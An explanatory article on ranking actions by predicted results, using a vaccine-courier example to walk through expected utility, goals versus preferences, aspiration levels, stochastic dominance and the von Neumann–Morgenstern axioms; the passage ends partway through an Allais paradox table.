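# Ranking actions by comparing their predicted results with goals

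## What does a system need in order to rank actions by their predicted results?

Ranking actions by their predicted results means working out what each available action would probably lead to, judging those results against a goal, and choosing the action with the best predicted results. A person, an animal or a computer program can do this. The mathematics comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics. AI researchers build programs that plan this way, and psychologists have devised tests of whether animals do something similar.

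To rank actions, a system needs predictions of what each action would lead to and a goal that orders those outcomes from better to worse. Neither can replace the other. A traveler who wants to reach the sea can't tell which of two roads to take without knowing where they lead, and knowing that one leads to the sea and the other to the mountains doesn't settle the choice if she has no preference between them.

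### From a list of actions to a choice

The system starts with a set of possible actions. Its world model, the part that makes the predictions, takes each action and information about the present situation and returns the possible results, usually with a probability for each. A result, which decision theorists call an outcome, is any state or course of events that an action may lead to. The system then uses the goal to give each result a number. A comparison step combines these numbers with the probabilities into one value per action, and the system takes the action with the highest value.

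Consider a program at a medical depot that must get vaccine to a clinic by noon. It can send the van by the motorway, send it by a back road, or wait for another van. The program scores results by utility, a number that is higher for better results and whose gaps carry meaning: 1 if the vaccine arrives on time, 0.7 if it arrives an hour late, 0 if it never arrives. To get the expected utility of an action, the program multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. (The theory of expected utility gives the reasons for combining them in this way.)

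| Action | Predicted results | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | on time 0.8, never arrives 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 |
| Back road | on time 0.6, an hour late 0.4 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 |
| Wait for another van | an hour late for certain | 1 × 0.7 = 0.70 |

The back road ranks first because it never leads to the loss of all the vaccine, even though the motorway is more likely to get it there on time.

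This example contains two orderings that are easy to confuse. The order of results (on time, then late, then never) comes from the goal alone. The ranking of actions (back road, then motorway, then waiting) comes from the goal and the predictions together. If a traffic report lowers the chance that the motorway delivery fails from 0.2 to 0.1, the motorway's expected utility rises to 0.90 and it overtakes the back road, even though the goal hasn't changed.

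The order of the results is enough to rank the back road above waiting. At worst, the back road gets the vaccine there an hour late, which is also what waiting guarantees, so the back road is better whatever the exact utilities are. The order isn't enough to choose between the motorway and the back road. If a late delivery is worth 0.4 instead of 0.7, the results stay in the same order, but the back road's expected utility falls to 0.76 and the motorway ranks above it.

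Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length proposal for designing the goals of an advanced AI, gives a general version of the calculation. He uses "supergoal" for an end that has value of its own, and "desirability" for the value of states and actions alike. In symbols:

D(w) = Σᵢ fᵢ(w) · dᵢ

D(a) = Σ_w P(w | a) · D(w)

Here fᵢ(w) is the degree to which the state w fulfils supergoal i, dᵢ is the desirability of that supergoal, and P(w | a) is the probability that action a results in w. For a continuous range of states, the sum in the lower line becomes an integral. The courier program has a single supergoal, delivery, with a desirability of 1 and degrees of fulfilment of 1, 0.7 and 0. The formula also allows several supergoals, including negative ones. If the depot gives damage to the van a desirability of −0.1 and the back road always causes damage, the back road's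 score drops from 0.88 to 0.78 and the motorway ranks first. Summing over supergoals assumes that they are independent, so one that matters only if another fails would need different treatment.

A system's goal and predictions together determine its action, so an observer cannot infer either one from the action alone. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that water wets things puts the sponge in water, and so does a mind that wants a burnt sponge and believes that water burns things.

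### Stored responses

A system can act usefully without ranking actions by their predicted results. The depot could keep a table that lists the back road as the route for getting vaccine to the clinic before noon, and a program could look up the answer. The lookup is fast and requires no prediction. Yudkowsky's example of a thermostat works similarly. It switches on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, which steers the room towards 73. He calls this goal-oriented behaviour, and reserves the term "goal-oriented cognition" for a mind that chooses by comparing the projected future with a desired one.

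The table and the predicting program may send the van by the same road every day for a year, but they can choose differently when the goal changes. Suppose the clinic announces that it will now close at noon, so a late delivery is worth nothing. The predicting program changes the value of a late delivery from 0.7 to 0 and gets 0.80 for the motorway, 0.60 for the back road and 0 for waiting. It switches to the motorway before any delivery has gone wrong. The table will still contain "take the back road" until somebody rewrites the entry or enough wasted trips retrain the system.

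This advantage holds only if the world model predicts what the new goal concerns. If the clinic starts to reject vaccine that has got too warm, the program cannot re-rank its actions using a model that forecasts only arrival times.

Psychologists use the same contrast to find out how an animal controls its actions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews experiments that use reinforcer devaluation, also called outcome devaluation. The experimenters first train a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, separately from any lever pressing, they make the rat dislike the pellets by pairing them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat sick. Control rats get the same pellets and the same injection, but on different days. Finally, all the rats can press the lever, but pressing now produces no pellets.

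That last detail makes the test informative. After the rat has learned to dislike the pellets, pressing the lever never produces one, so the rat can't learn from experience that pressing has become a bad idea. If it still presses less than the control rats, the natural explanation is that it has combined two things it learned separately, that the lever yields pellets and that pellets are nasty. Psychologists call this goal-directed action. A rat that keeps pressing as before, for a pellet it would refuse to eat, is acting out of habit, which means the situation triggers the response regardless of the food's current value.

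*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version that uses satiety instead of sickness. Before each test, the mice had access to a flavoured liquid food for 45 minutes, either the flavour they had earned in training or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other. They had consumed similar amounts of each, so fullness does not explain the difference.

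The devaluation test shows that an animal's response depends on what the result is worth to it now, but not that rats attach probabilities to results or calculate anything like an expected utility.

Real habits are also more complicated than a lookup table. Practice tends to produce them, but whether a habit forms doesn't depend only on the amount of practice. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, with food available in about half of the tones, and the pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. When rats can press freely for long stretches, about 360 rewarded presses can be enough for a habit. A habit did form when food was available in every tone. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to a behaviour once its reward is fully predictable. This can't be the complete explanation, because rats that used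 the insertion of the lever as their cue formed habits whether or not the reward was certain.

A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can also restore goal-directed control, without relearning. Bouton concludes that habit learning inhibits this control but does not erase it. A recent quantitative model of habit assumes instead that the habit permanently replaces it. If Bouton is right, a rat with a habit is like a depot that uses the table every day but still has the unused predicting program on the same computer.

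### How a means becomes desirable

Most things a planner pursues are valuable only because they make better actions possible. Suppose a locked gate closes the back road, and somebody at the depot can fetch the key. The key itself doesn't help the clinic, but with it the best action is worth 0.88, compared with 0.80 for taking the motorway without it, so the key is worth 0.08. If the van crew has only a 50% chance of getting the key before the van has to leave, looking for it is worth 0.04.

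The key can lose this value in two ways. If the clinic decides to close at noon, the goal changes, the back road falls to 0.60, and the program has no reason to use the road that the key opens. If the traffic report raises the motorway to 0.90, the key is also worth nothing, even though the goal hasn't changed.

Yudkowsky calls an arrangement of this kind a causal goal system. If A is desirable and the system predicts that B leads to A, then B inherits desirability from A for as long as A stays desirable and the prediction stands. In his numerical example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, so the system chooses A. A passes only the difference, 14.81, back to the events that lead to it, because the system can get 8.94 without A. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A therefore gets 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If a goal that A serves becomes less desirable and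 A drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and E's desirability falls to 8.35, even though E and its chance of leading to A have not changed.

Desirability usually passes along a whole chain of predictions, but Yudkowsky notes exceptions. C may normally lead to B, and B to A, even though C never leads to A. For example, skipping the loading normally lets a van leave early, and vans that leave early normally deliver on time, but a van that skipped the loading has no vaccine in it. A system would wrongly approve of skipping the loading if it passed desirability along the chain one link at a time instead of predicting what that particular action leads to.

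If all desirability is inherited in this way, subgoals are only predictions. What Yudkowsky calls a cleanly causal goal system contains only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. The subgoal "get the key" is shorthand for the belief that getting the key leads to a better delivery. With unlimited computing power, a system could drop subgoals and predict how far each possible action would fulfil the supergoals. Yudkowsky's formula for the desirability of an action contains no subgoals.

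No real system has that much computing power, so Yudkowsky treats the formula as a standard to approximate, and subgoals as intermediate results that a system stores to save work. His example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched enormous numbers of positions by brute force and still had to judge many of them by counting pieces, even though pieces matter only because they help a player win.

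Storing subgoals brings back some of the problems with the depot's table. A stored subgoal can remain in place after the goal or prediction behind it has changed, if the system hasn't yet updated it. As a precaution, Yudkowsky suggests retracing the complete path from subgoal to supergoal before acting, whenever that takes little enough effort. But he doesn't think that every fixed rule is a mistake. Someone who always leaves 30 minutes early for the airport, even on days when the extra time looks wasted, is allowing for delays that their world model leaves out, and missing a flight is much worse than waiting half an hour.

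### Older roots

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was an influential early attempt to describe goals in both machines and animals. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime effort to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it.

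Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though its movement is orderly. They were most interested in negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls the next movement. Some feedback systems also predict. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes higher-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. This comes close to predicting the result of one's own action, but the essay doesn't describe a system that compares the predicted results of several actions it could take.

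Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came closer in the late 1950s with the General Problem Solver, a program that searched for a sequence of steps from a starting state to a goal state. It needed a description of the goal state (or a test for having reached it), terms for describing states, and a set of operators that change one state into another, each with conditions for its use. In its main technique, means-ends analysis, the program finds a difference between the present state and the goal and picks an operator that reduces it. If the operator's conditions don't yet hold, meeting them becomes a subgoal. For the courier, the difference is that the vaccine is at the depot instead of the clinic. Driving reduces this difference, but the back road requires an open gate, so fetching the key becomes a subgoal.

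The key matters here because of the delivery, much as it does in Yudkowsky's scheme, but its value isn't expressed as a number. This kind of goal test returns only yes or no. If the test is "vaccine at the clinic by noon", a delivery at one o'clock and a delivery that never arrives both fail.

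## How does a goal put results in order, and when is a result desirable?

A yes-or-no goal ranks every result that meets it above every result that doesn't, but it doesn't rank the results within either group, which can lead the courier program to a bad choice.

Suppose the program uses only the noon test and picks the action most likely to pass. The motorway passes with probability 0.8, the back road with 0.6 and waiting with 0, so the program chooses the motorway, although the back road has the higher expected utility. If the goal is loosened to "vaccine at the clinic by one o'clock", the back road and waiting both pass for certain. The program then has no reason to choose the back road over waiting, although the back road is never later and usually earlier. If a flood holds up every van until after noon, no action passes the noon test, so the program cannot use it to rank the actions.

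Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, pointed out that a goal gives no basis for choosing among plans when all of them achieve it or when none does. Many planning programs of the time handled these cases with heuristic evaluation functions, scores that programmers added case by case without a theory to justify them. Wellman and Doyle instead took preferences over results as basic and treated a goal as a useful approximation to those preferences.

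The approximation was very common. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, searched the proceedings of three AI planning conferences from the 1990s and found 67 papers that presented a planning algorithm and made clear what counted as success. In 55 of them, success meant only reaching a goal state. Haddawy and Hanks had shown earlier that the plan most likely to reach the goal is guaranteed to have the highest expected utility only if utility takes just two values, a high one for every result that meets the goal and a low one for every other result. The courier's utilities take three values (1, 0.7 and 0), so there is no such guarantee.

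### Preferring the goal, all else equal

If preferences are basic, having a goal could mean that every result that meets the goal is better than every result that doesn't. Wellman and Doyle test this reading on the hungry monkey, a standard example in AI planning, whose goal is to have bananas. Results that meet this goal can still differ in how long the monkey took, how many bananas it has, how good they are, and whether it slipped on a peel along the way. A monkey with one bad banana and a broken leg is worse off than a healthy monkey with none, but judging by the goal alone, breaking a leg for a banana would not be a mistake.

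*Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) shows that the reading works even less well with several goals. Suppose every high-paid job is at least as good as every low-paid one, and every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. Now compare a high-paid job with long hours and a low-paid job with short hours. The high-paid job is at least as good under the pay rule and no better under the hours rule, so the two jobs must tie. The same happens with any number of goals, as long as none of them implies another. Only three grades remain: results that meet every goal, results that meet none, and results that meet some but not all, which all tie. Nobody could then add that they would accept long hours for high pay.

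Wellman and Doyle therefore compare results only when they match in every other respect. They split the description of a result into two parts, whether it meets the goal G and everything else, b. G is a goal if

(G, b) ≽ (not G, b) for every b that is possible both with and without G,

where ≽ means "at least as good as". It is a strict goal if the result on the left is also better outright for at least one b. The other circumstances may make a goal pointless, but they can never make it something to avoid.

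On-time arrival is a goal for the depot in this sense if the depot would rather have the vaccine arrive on time than late when the fuel burnt and the van's condition are the same either way. This doesn't determine how the depot ranks an on-time delivery that wrecks the van against a late one that leaves it intact. People also commit themselves to pursuing a goal when they adopt it, and Wellman and Doyle's definition leaves that out.

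### The raincoat

Whether something counts as a goal can depend on how one describes the results. In Wellman and Doyle's example, a man cares about three facts: whether he is wearing a raincoat, whether he is out in the rain, and whether his dog has fleas. He would rather stay out of the rain, and he would rather the dog had no fleas. He wants to wear the raincoat when he is in the rain but not otherwise. If these three facts describe each result, staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Wearing the raincoat isn't a goal, and neither is going without it, because which he prefers depends on whether he is in the rain.

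The same results can also be described by four facts: whether he is wearing the raincoat, whether the dog is free of fleas, whether he is "wearing the raincoat and out of the rain", and whether he is "not wearing the raincoat and out of the rain". If he is out of the rain, putting the coat on or taking it off changes both compound facts, so the raincoat can't change while everything else stays fixed. The only pairs of results that differ in the raincoat alone are those in which he is in the rain, where both compound facts are false. He prefers the coat in those pairs, so wearing it becomes a goal under this description, although his preferences have not changed.

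The problem extends beyond the raincoat example. Suppose that under some description neither a statement nor its opposite is a strict goal. Wellman and Doyle prove that either the person is indifferent to the statement under every description, or one description makes it a strict goal and another makes its opposite a strict goal. Neither description needs to contain a redundant fact. They also show that if the facts in a description can occur in every combination, whatever is a goal under that description is a goal under all the others.

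The man can avoid the trouble by building the condition into the goal ("wear a raincoat or stay out of the rain") or by finding the aim behind it ("stay dry"). He can also state the goal for rainy situations only. Boutilier's *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals* develops this last idea. One example in the paper is an order to collect a shipment from one wholesaler by 9 a.m., or from a different wholesaler if it is a holiday. In Boutilier's logic, B is ideal given A if B holds in the best of the situations where A holds. A fact such as the holiday can then change what the system should aim for without changing its underlying preferences.

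### What a set of goals leaves open

Suppose the depot has three yes-or-no goals: the vaccine arrives by noon, the van comes back undamaged, and the driver finishes by five. Here are three results that differ only in which of these goals they meet.

| Result | Vaccine by noon | Van undamaged | Driver finishes by five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |

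B is at least as good as C, because it meets every goal that C meets. The goals don't rank A against B or C. An order with gaps of this kind is a partial order, and Wellman and Doyle prove that no method could fill the gaps from the goals alone. When the facts can vary in every combination, the goals rank one result above another exactly when every preference order that fits the goals does too. Some people running a depot with these three goals would choose A over B, and others would choose B over A.

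Even ranking B above C requires the two results to match in everything the goals leave out. If B burns more fuel and the depot has no goal about fuel, the ranking no longer follows from the goals. Real plans nearly always differ in some such way, and Wellman and Doyle accept that goals alone can rarely justify what a planner does.

An agent can also achieve a goal and be worse off. "Van undamaged" is a goal for the depot, but the surest way to achieve it is to leave the van in the garage, and then the clinic gets no vaccine. Similarly, taking the motorway makes on-time arrival more likely but lowers expected utility. This can happen because the definition compares results with everything else held fixed, whereas an action usually changes several things at once.

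Planning programs often break a goal into parts and pursue each one separately, which can go wrong for a similar reason. Wellman and Doyle show that "X and Y" can be a goal when neither X nor Y is a goal on its own. For example, the depot may want the vaccine in the van and the van's cooling switched on. Vaccine in a warm van is worse than vaccine in the depot's refrigerator, and cooling an empty van wastes fuel. A program that treated "vaccine in the van" as a separate goal would load the vaccine even if the cooling were broken.

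### Credit for partial success

Haddawy and Hanks keep the goals but give each one a utility function, so that a result can meet a goal to some degree. In one of their examples, the goal is to have block B on top of a red block. Success has a utility of 1, having B on a block of another colour has a utility of 0.7, and not having B on any block has a utility of 0.

Lateness works in a similar way. A deadline goal has a deadline, a horizon after which success is worth nothing, and weights for the times in between. In the worked example, the goal is to deliver four tons of tomatoes to a warehouse by a deadline, and credit falls a little with each minute over the next 40 minutes. Delivering two tons in the first minute after the deadline scores 40/41, and delivering them a minute later scores 39/41. One plan has an even chance of delivering both tons in the first minute or delivering one then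 and the other a minute later, so its expected utility is 39.75/41, or about 0.970. Another has a 40% chance of delivering both tons in the first minute and a 60% chance of delivering both a minute later, which gives 39.4/41, or about 0.961. The first plan ranks slightly higher, although both would fail a yes-or-no test for four tons.

A goal can also cover a period of time. Haddawy and Hanks call this a maintenance goal and give the example of keeping a temperature between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. The depot needs a goal like this for the vaccine, because a load that had warmed up on the way and cooled down again would still show an acceptable temperature at the clinic door.

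Boutilier had objected to an earlier version of their model on the grounds that partial success isn't always worth something. Narrowly missing a deadline can be worse than ignoring the task. If the clinic turns away late vaccine and the load spoils on the way home, the depot would have done better to leave it in the refrigerator. This is a good objection to any rule that automatically gives more credit for getting closer to the goal. It isn't an objection to numerical scores themselves, because the depot can give a spoiled load a lower score than a load that never left.

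### Weights and strict priority

A system with several goals needs a rule for combining their scores. In Haddawy and Hanks's simplest version, the total is a weighted sum like Yudkowsky's sum over supergoals, with an extra term for resources such as fuel, money and wear on the van. The ratio of two goals' weights determines how much success on one the system will give up for more success on the other.

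Under strict priority, any result that meets the most important goal ranks above any result that doesn't, and the next goal matters only when results tie on the first. Suppose the depot's three goals, in order of importance, are arrival by noon (weight 0.4), an undamaged van (0.3) and the driver's hours (0.3). Strict priority and weighting then order the results differently.

| Result | Weighted score | Place by weights | Place by strict priority |
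| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: by noon, van damaged, driver late | 0.4 | second | first |
| B: after noon, van undamaged, driver done by five | 0.6 | first | second |
| C: after noon, van undamaged, driver late | 0.3 | third | third |

Both rules put B above C, as the partial order requires, but they rank A and B, which the partial order leaves unranked, in opposite orders. Partial credit would change the weighted order again. If the vaccine reaches the clinic an hour late in B and C, and a late delivery still earns 0.7 on the first goal, B rises to 0.88 and C to 0.58, while A stays at 0.4 and drops to last.

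Weights can imitate strict priority among yes-or-no goals if each weight is larger than the sum of all lower weights. Weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 put the results in the order A, B, C. The two methods can disagree when results are uncertain. One plan might have a 50% chance of arrival by noon but be certain to fail the other two goals, while a second has a 49% chance and is certain to meet both. A planner that compares the chances of meeting the top goal first, and considers the other goals only if those chances tie, picks the first plan. The weighted sum favors the second, 0.71 to 0.29. Haddawy and Hanks suggest comparing plans goal by goal because it saves computation, but this can mean giving up nearly everything else for one more percentage point on the top goal.

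The weighted sum, like Yudkowsky's, assumes that the goals are independent in value. Haddawy and Hanks show how this assumption can fail with the example of a truck that must be loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., where either half without the other is worth little. They solve this by making "loaded and fuelled" a single goal that scores 0 unless both parts hold. They distinguish this from a case in which the truck should be clean and at the depot by noon, but the only road there is muddy. The mud may prevent the planner from achieving both goals, but each goal can still have the same value whether or not the truck meets the other, so the sum is still correct.

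### Better and desirable

With utilities, weights or priorities, a system can determine which of two results is better, but that doesn't make either of them desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a preference evaluates one thing relative to another, whereas "good" and "is desired" evaluate one thing alone. *Detaching Betterness From Value* considers examples suggesting that "x is better than y" implies neither that x is valuable nor that y has negative value. For instance, losing one crate of vaccine is better than losing two, but it still isn't good.

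The numbers on a utility scale don't settle the matter either, because the scale has no natural zero. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change how the actions compare. For example, multiplying the courier's utilities by 10 and subtracting 8 gives 2 for on time, −1 for an hour late and −8 for never. The expected utilities of the back road, the motorway and waiting change from 0.88, 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.8, 0 and −1. The ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, but waiting now has a negative score even though it is no worse an option than before.

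Calling a result desirable therefore requires a baseline, with desirable results above it and undesirable ones below. Several baselines are reasonable.

One possible baseline is the result of doing nothing new, which is what happens if the program doesn't intervene. If that means waiting for the other van, the baseline is 0.70 and both roads are desirable. Yudkowsky's rule for passing desirability back to a means also subtracts what the system could get without that means. It is hard to decide what counts as doing nothing new. If the depot sends the van by the back road every day, the baseline is 0.88 and switching to the motorway is undesirable.

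An **aspiration level** is a level that someone has set as good enough. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) gives the example of a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. He notes that psychologists would put the boundary at the aspiration level, while economists would put it at the price where the owner is indifferent between selling and keeping the house. The economists' boundary is close to the baseline of doing nothing new, but an aspiration level can be higher or lower. If the depot sets its aspiration level at an expected utility of 0.85, only the back road meets it.

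**The value of learning nothing new.** This baseline comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, and Schwarz explains it in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. Jeffrey treats the desirability of a statement as its value as news. Jeffrey's formula has the same form as Yudkowsky's for the desirability of an action, with the statement in place of the action. It gives a desirability of zero to any statement bound to be true, such as "the vaccine will arrive or it won't". Hearing such a statement teaches nobody anything, so it is neither good news nor bad.

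Suppose a nurse at the clinic thinks the depot is equally likely to take each of the three actions. Before any news arrives, her expectation is the average of 0.80, 0.88 and 0.70, or about 0.793. "They took the back road" is good news to her, "they took the motorway" is very slightly good news, and "they're waiting for another van" is bad news. If she were 80% sure of the back road and split the rest evenly between the other two actions, her expectation would be 0.854 and the motorway would be bad news.

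The table shows how far each action lies above or below the three baselines, using the nurse's even odds for Jeffrey's zero.

| Baseline | Level | Motorway | Back road | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing nothing new | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.18 | 0 |
| Aspiration level | 0.85 | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.15 |
| Jeffrey's zero | 0.793 | +0.007 | +0.087 | −0.093 |

Under an aspiration level, every action may be desirable, or none may be. But Jeffrey's zero is an average, so unless all the actions that the nurse thinks possible are equally good, at least one is good news and at least one is bad news.

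Jeffrey's zero also moves as people learn. Once the nurse knows that the van is on the motorway, this is no longer news, so the motorway's desirability falls from 0.007 to 0 if she resets her zero. It stays at 0.007 if she keeps the old one. Schwarz argues that neither answer is the correct one, just as neither Celsius nor Fahrenheit is the correct temperature scale, though he advises against switching between scales. Both choices have intuitive support. Suppose someone has one of two independent benefits, each worth $5 to her. She would pay $5 for the other, which fits a scale that resets to zero, but her happiness with both would fit a scale that still counts the first.

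An action and its results can also get different labels. If the depot applies the level of 0.85 to single results, arriving on time is desirable and arriving an hour late is not. The back road is still desirable as an action, even though it has a 40% chance of leading to an undesirable result.

### When the baseline changes the choice

If the program calculates the value of every action and chooses the action with the highest value, the baseline affects only the label. Subtracting the same number from every value doesn't change their order or the gaps between them. In every row of the table, the back road's value is 0.08 higher than the motorway's.

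The baseline matters when the program stops at the first action that is good enough. Suppose it examines the motorway first. With an aspiration level of 0.75, it accepts the motorway and never examines the back road. With a level of 0.85, it rejects the motorway and accepts the back road. With a level of 0.90, it rejects every action and needs another rule to choose one.

A seller who would prefer $25,000 for a house may still accept a satisfactory offer of $16,000 because, as Simon points out, offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each before seeing the next. Searching can also take a lot of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking for moves that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

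Simon's rule applies the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory to results. The program first classifies the results, then searches for an action that can lead only to satisfactory ones. If arriving an hour late is satisfactory, the back road and waiting both qualify, but the motorway doesn't because the vaccine might be lost. If only on-time arrival is satisfactory, no action qualifies. Simon acknowledges that there may be no suitable action, or more than one. Like a yes-or-no goal, the boundary splits results into two groups, so moving it can change which action is chosen.

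The choice of baseline also matters if the program acts only when it finds a desirable option and otherwise waits. Suppose a landslide closes the back road, leaving the motorway, which is worth 0.80, or waiting, which is worth 0.70. If the baseline is 0.70, the motorway is desirable and the van leaves. If the program uses an aspiration level of 0.85 instead, the motorway isn't desirable, so the program waits and gets the worse result. This rule is safe only if the baseline is the value of what the program will do when it doesn't act.

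The position of zero on the utility scale matters when a program adds up scores over different numbers of results. Suppose one day has two deliveries that each arrive an hour late, another has one delivery that arrives on time, and a trip the van doesn't make adds nothing to the total. With the original utilities, the two late deliveries total 1.4 and the on-time delivery scores 1, so the first day ranks higher. If the program first subtracts 0.85 from each delivery's score, the late deliveries total −0.30 and the on-time delivery scores 0.15, so the second day ranks higher. The order reverses because each late delivery now scores less than no trip at all.

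## How are actions ranked when their results are uncertain?

When results are uncertain, the courier program ranks actions by expected utility, which is also the standard rule in decision theory. In symbols:

EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) · u(x)

Here u(x) is the utility of result x, and P(x | a) is the probability of x if the program takes action a. (Decision theorists disagree about whether this should be a conditional or a causal probability, but the two are equal in the courier example.) The sum depends on how much better one result is than another, which ranking the results from best to worst doesn't specify.

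### What the order of results settles

Suppose the depot tells the program only that on time is better than late and late is better than never. The program can give on-time delivery a utility of 1 and no delivery a utility of 0, but any number in between for late delivery is consistent with that ranking.

| Utility of an hour late | Motorway | Back road | Waiting | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
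| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | back road, waiting, motorway |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | back road, motorway, waiting |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | back road and motorway tie, then waiting |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.30 | motorway, back road, waiting |

The order of the actions changes between rows, although the order of the results stays the same. The motorway ranks above the back road when the utility of lateness is below 0.5, and it ranks below waiting when that utility is above 0.8. The back road ranks above waiting in every row.

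First-order stochastic dominance explains why that one comparison holds. One action dominates another in this sense if it is at least as likely to reach or exceed any given level of result, and more likely to do so for at least one level.

| Action | Chance of arriving on time | Chance of arriving at most an hour late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Back road | 0.6 | 1 |
| Waiting | 0 | 1 |

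The back road is as good as waiting in the right-hand column and better in the other, so it dominates waiting. The motorway is better than the back road in one column and worse in the other, so neither dominates. The same is true of the motorway and waiting.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, list several equivalent definitions of dominance. According to one of them, an action dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects the order of results. Splitting the courier's expected utility into steps shows why:

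EU = P(at most an hour late) × u(late) + P(on time) × (1 − u(late))

For the back road this is 1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.88, as before. The steps from never to late and from late to on time are both improvements, whatever their sizes, so an action with better chances at every step always ranks higher. When each action has the better chance at a different step, as with the two roads, the ranking depends on the sizes of the steps.

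Dominance is harder to define when results have several aspects. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of meeting both the noon goal and the undamaged-van goal, and a 50% chance of meeting neither. A second plan always meets exactly one of them, and each is equally likely to be the one met. Each goal has a 50% chance under either plan, but the first plan is more likely to meet both and also more likely to miss both. Castagnoli and Li Calzi define an upper and a lower kind of dominance for such cases, and here they rank the two plans in opposite orders. A depot that gets little from meeting only one goal would choose the first plan, while a depot that mainly wants to avoid missing both would choose the second.

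### Measuring the gaps

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to measure how much better one result is than another. For example, the depot might choose between a delivery that is certain to be an hour late and a gamble that gives on-time delivery with probability p and no delivery otherwise. If the depot is indifferent when p is 0.7, the late delivery has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where no delivery is 0 and on-time delivery is 1.

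The unit and the zero point are arbitrary because the depot's choices reveal only where a result lies relative to two others, whose numbers somebody has to pick first. For the same reason, we can't tell from the numbers whether one depot cares more than another. Two depots could have identical utilities even if a lost delivery is a disaster for one and a nuisance for the other.

The method assumes that the depot values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces this assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between gambles.

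Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. A depot with three goals and no weights fails this condition because it has no ranking for some pairs of results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder example, a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think a rational person may have no preference here. Most decision theorists require only that the person could add the missing preferences without breaking the other conditions.

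Transitivity requires that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. The usual defence is the money pump. Suppose someone breaks the rule by strictly preferring A to C. Starting with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. They end up with A again, minus the payment, and somebody could repeat the trades.

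Under continuity, if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people who say that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny risk of being hit by a car. Strict priority among goals violates continuity. If noon arrival has strict priority, even a tiny chance of it outweighs certain success on every other goal, so no mixture is exactly as good as the option in between.

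Independence requires that if someone prefers one lottery to another, they still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Both roads give at least a 0.6 chance of arriving on time. In the remaining 0.4, the back road delivers an hour late, while the motorway is equally likely to deliver on time or never. By independence, the depot can ignore the shared 0.6 and compare a certain late delivery with a coin toss between delivery on time and no delivery. The coin toss is worth 0.5, so the ranking switches when a late delivery is also worth 0.5.

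The theorem states that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they rank options by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from its unit and zero point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage (1954) used a different set of axioms to derive both the utilities and the probabilities from a person's preferences. Neither theorem shows that a goal is sensible, since a depot's staff could prefer that its vaccine arrive late and still satisfy every axiom.

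### The Allais choices

Independence is the most disputed of the four. In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate it. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) can be described as drawing one ticket from a hundred.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
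| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

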